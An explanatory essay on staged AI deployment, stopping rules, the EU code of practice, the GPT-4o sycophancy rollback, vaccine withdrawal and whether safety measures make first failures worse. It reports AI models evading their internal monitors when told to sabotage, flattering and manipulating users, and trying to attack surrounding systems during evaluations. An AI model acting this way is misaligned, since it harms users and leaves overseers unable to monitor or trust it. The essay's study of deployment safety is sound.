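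OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised, so the company can halt one task without withdrawing the model. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. If the monitors find nothing during a deployment step, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that couldn't evade them.

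### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Those who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify severe, large-scale risks and test the model for them. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for errors in its tests. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions could work much like a stopping rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk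 to accept but must define this in advance, so they can't simply relax the standard when a release is due.

After release, the company must monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the risks stop being acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months.

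The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. With a delay like that, a company could meet the five-day deadline and still report a breach 12 days after it happened.

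The code mentions gradually expanding access as one possible safety measure but doesn't require it. A company could assess a model fully, release it to everyone on the same day and still comply if it had good grounds for considering the risks acceptable.

### What a clean step proves

By the rule of three, n uses without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the next step is k times larger, it contains kn uses, so the number of failures it could bring is up to about

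$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

The number of failures a company could see in its next step depends on how many times larger that step is than the number of clean uses before it. A company that goes from 1,000 clean uses to a step of 10,000 could see about 30 failures, and so could one that goes from 100 million to a billion. The second company has ruled out much lower failure rates, but its next step is so much larger that it has no better assurance about how many failures the step could bring.

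Smaller steps reduce this number. If each step is as large as all the use before it, k is 1 and the limit is about three failures. Getting from 1,000 total uses to a billion then takes 20 steps, compared with six if total use grows tenfold each time.

Expanding deployment in steps helps mainly by limiting how many failures happen before someone stops. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and its developer checks for failures after each step and stops if there have been any.

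| Release plan | Average number of failures before stopping |
|---|---|
| A billion uses in one step | 1,000 |
| Start with 1,000 uses and make each step ten times larger | 4.3 |
| Start with 1,000 uses and make each step twice as large | 1.4 |

If each failure exposes one customer's bank details, either of the gradual plans is much better than the third. But at least one failure is almost certain under all three plans, so if a single failure would be a catastrophe, expanding in steps only delays it.

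The calculation also assumes that the developer notices failures and that they are independent. The savings agents that all sell together violate the second assumption. A release to 1% of savers could go perfectly, because the agents don't hold enough to move the market, and the crash would come at a later step. No number of earlier uses without a failure would put a limit on that danger, because the failure rate depends on how many people use the agent.

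### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a hard-to-notice failure in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

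Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the new version.

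The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people had probably used the update by then.

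A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A sycophantic model may therefore be more likely to pass than an honest one, which would put the likelihood ratio below 1. In that case, a pass should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy, and a larger sample would have made the misleading result more convincing.

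It was the testers who noticed the problem, though they had only a vague impression of it. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

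Withdrawal worked well here because OpenAI still had the old version, the harm was visible within days, and most of it was probably reversible. The benefit of expanding in steps is less clear, since the small trial had favoured the new version and the full rollout took only two days.

### Drugs and vaccines after approval

Medicine has long relied on discovering some drug harms after approval. A new drug has typically been tested on a few thousand patients by then. If 3,000 people take it and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases among the first million patients.

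RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, had unusually large trials. Five of the 10,054 infants who received it developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. One of the 4,633 who did not receive it also developed the condition. If the vaccine had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

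US regulators approved RotaShield in August 1998. By the following summer, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. Some infants develop the condition without the vaccine, so the 15 cases could have been a coincidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine in July 1999 while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Further studies found that the vaccine caused roughly one case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, mostly in the two weeks after the first dose. The makers of two later rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants before approval.

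This system worked because the reaction was distinctive, came soon after the dose and sent infants to hospital. Unlike doctors, AI companies can monitor every conversation instead of waiting for reports. But RotaShield took most of a year to reach 1.5 million doses, while OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users in two days.

### Harm that outpaces the steps

Fast growth makes slow harms much more expensive to discover. If the number of users doubles every T months, and a harm takes d months to become visible, then by the time anyone sees it the number of users has grown by a factor of

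$$2^{d/T}$$

If the number of users doubles every month, a harm that takes six months to appear will be discovered when there are 64 times as many users as at the start. If the number doubles every six months, there will be only twice as many.

Companies also replace models quickly. During 2026, Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If people who used these models for a year turned out to make worse decisions, it would be very hard to tell which version caused this, and withdrawing the current one might not help.

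A staged release can make harm easier to attribute if the company randomly chooses who gets access first, because the people still waiting form a comparison group. In the earlier example of a chatbot that raises the yearly rate of serious financial mistakes from 10% to 10.5%, groups of 20,000 people gave only an even chance of detecting the harm. Following 60,000 people in each group for a year would give at least an 80% chance. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so the main drawback would be making 60,000 people wait. Some of them would probably use a competitor's chatbot instead, which would weaken the comparison.

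A company can withdraw a model quickly when it has to. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July with a new filter that also blocks a larger number of harmless programming tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports.

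But Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few customers could have come to rely on it. After two years, some hospitals and banks might have no other way of doing the work they use a model for. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive with each successful step, so a stopping rule is hardest to follow when the most people are exposed. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

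### Whether safety measures make the first failure worse

Staged deployment is supposed to catch failures while they are small. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that many other safety measures delay failures until they are larger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse.

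The version about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle whose premises are hard to reject but whose conclusion is hard to believe. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later.

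Some evidence supports the third premise. Anthropic found Mythos Preview less prone to unwanted actions than its predecessor, so staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. When it did fail, the consequences tended to be worse. Anthropic compares this to a more skilled mountain guide taking clients to more dangerous places.

The first premise is much more doubtful. If failure isn't certain, a safety measure can make it less likely as well as delay it. A measure that makes a failure r times as damaging is still worth having if it cuts the probability of failure to less than 1/r of what it was. For example, if the failure would be three times as bad, the measure has to prevent more than two-thirds of failures.

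Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up in this way as AI becomes more powerful. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect reliability gets harder to achieve, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI also helped with safety, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. These are good reasons to expect the required reduction to be difficult, but they don't show that failure is certain, particularly since people could decide not to build more powerful systems.

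The argument also assumes that only the first failure matters. Suppose AI would otherwise fail once a year for ten years, with damage starting at 1 unit and doubling each year, for a total of 1,023. A measure that prevents the first nine failures makes the first one to occur 512 times as bad, but it roughly halves the total damage. Postponing failure makes things worse overall only if the early failures would have prevented some of the later ones.

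Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but people should obviously save it. They reply that the AI case is less clear-cut, because losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. This reply depends on people learning from small disasters. Yet they also answer critics who suggest that people could learn from failures and prevent later ones by saying that learning may be too slow, and slower learning reduces the benefit of letting small failures happen.

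OpenAI continued developing more capable models after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused some of its training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer, and then released a more capable model. It also learned from the attack, using the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's decision to continue is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to the failures that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, because an event that killed 10,000 people might halt development for much longer.

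Their argument is most convincing against measures that hide small failures and leave the cause in place. If a company patches each bad reply and then expands because complaints have fallen, the underlying fault remains and can cause a larger failure later. But a monitor that blocks an unauthorised payment and records the attempt gives the company a warning without the loss. The EU code lists near misses among the reasons to update a model's safety report. A company that counted blocked attempts under its stopping rule would sometimes halt at an early step, before any unauthorised payment had gone through.
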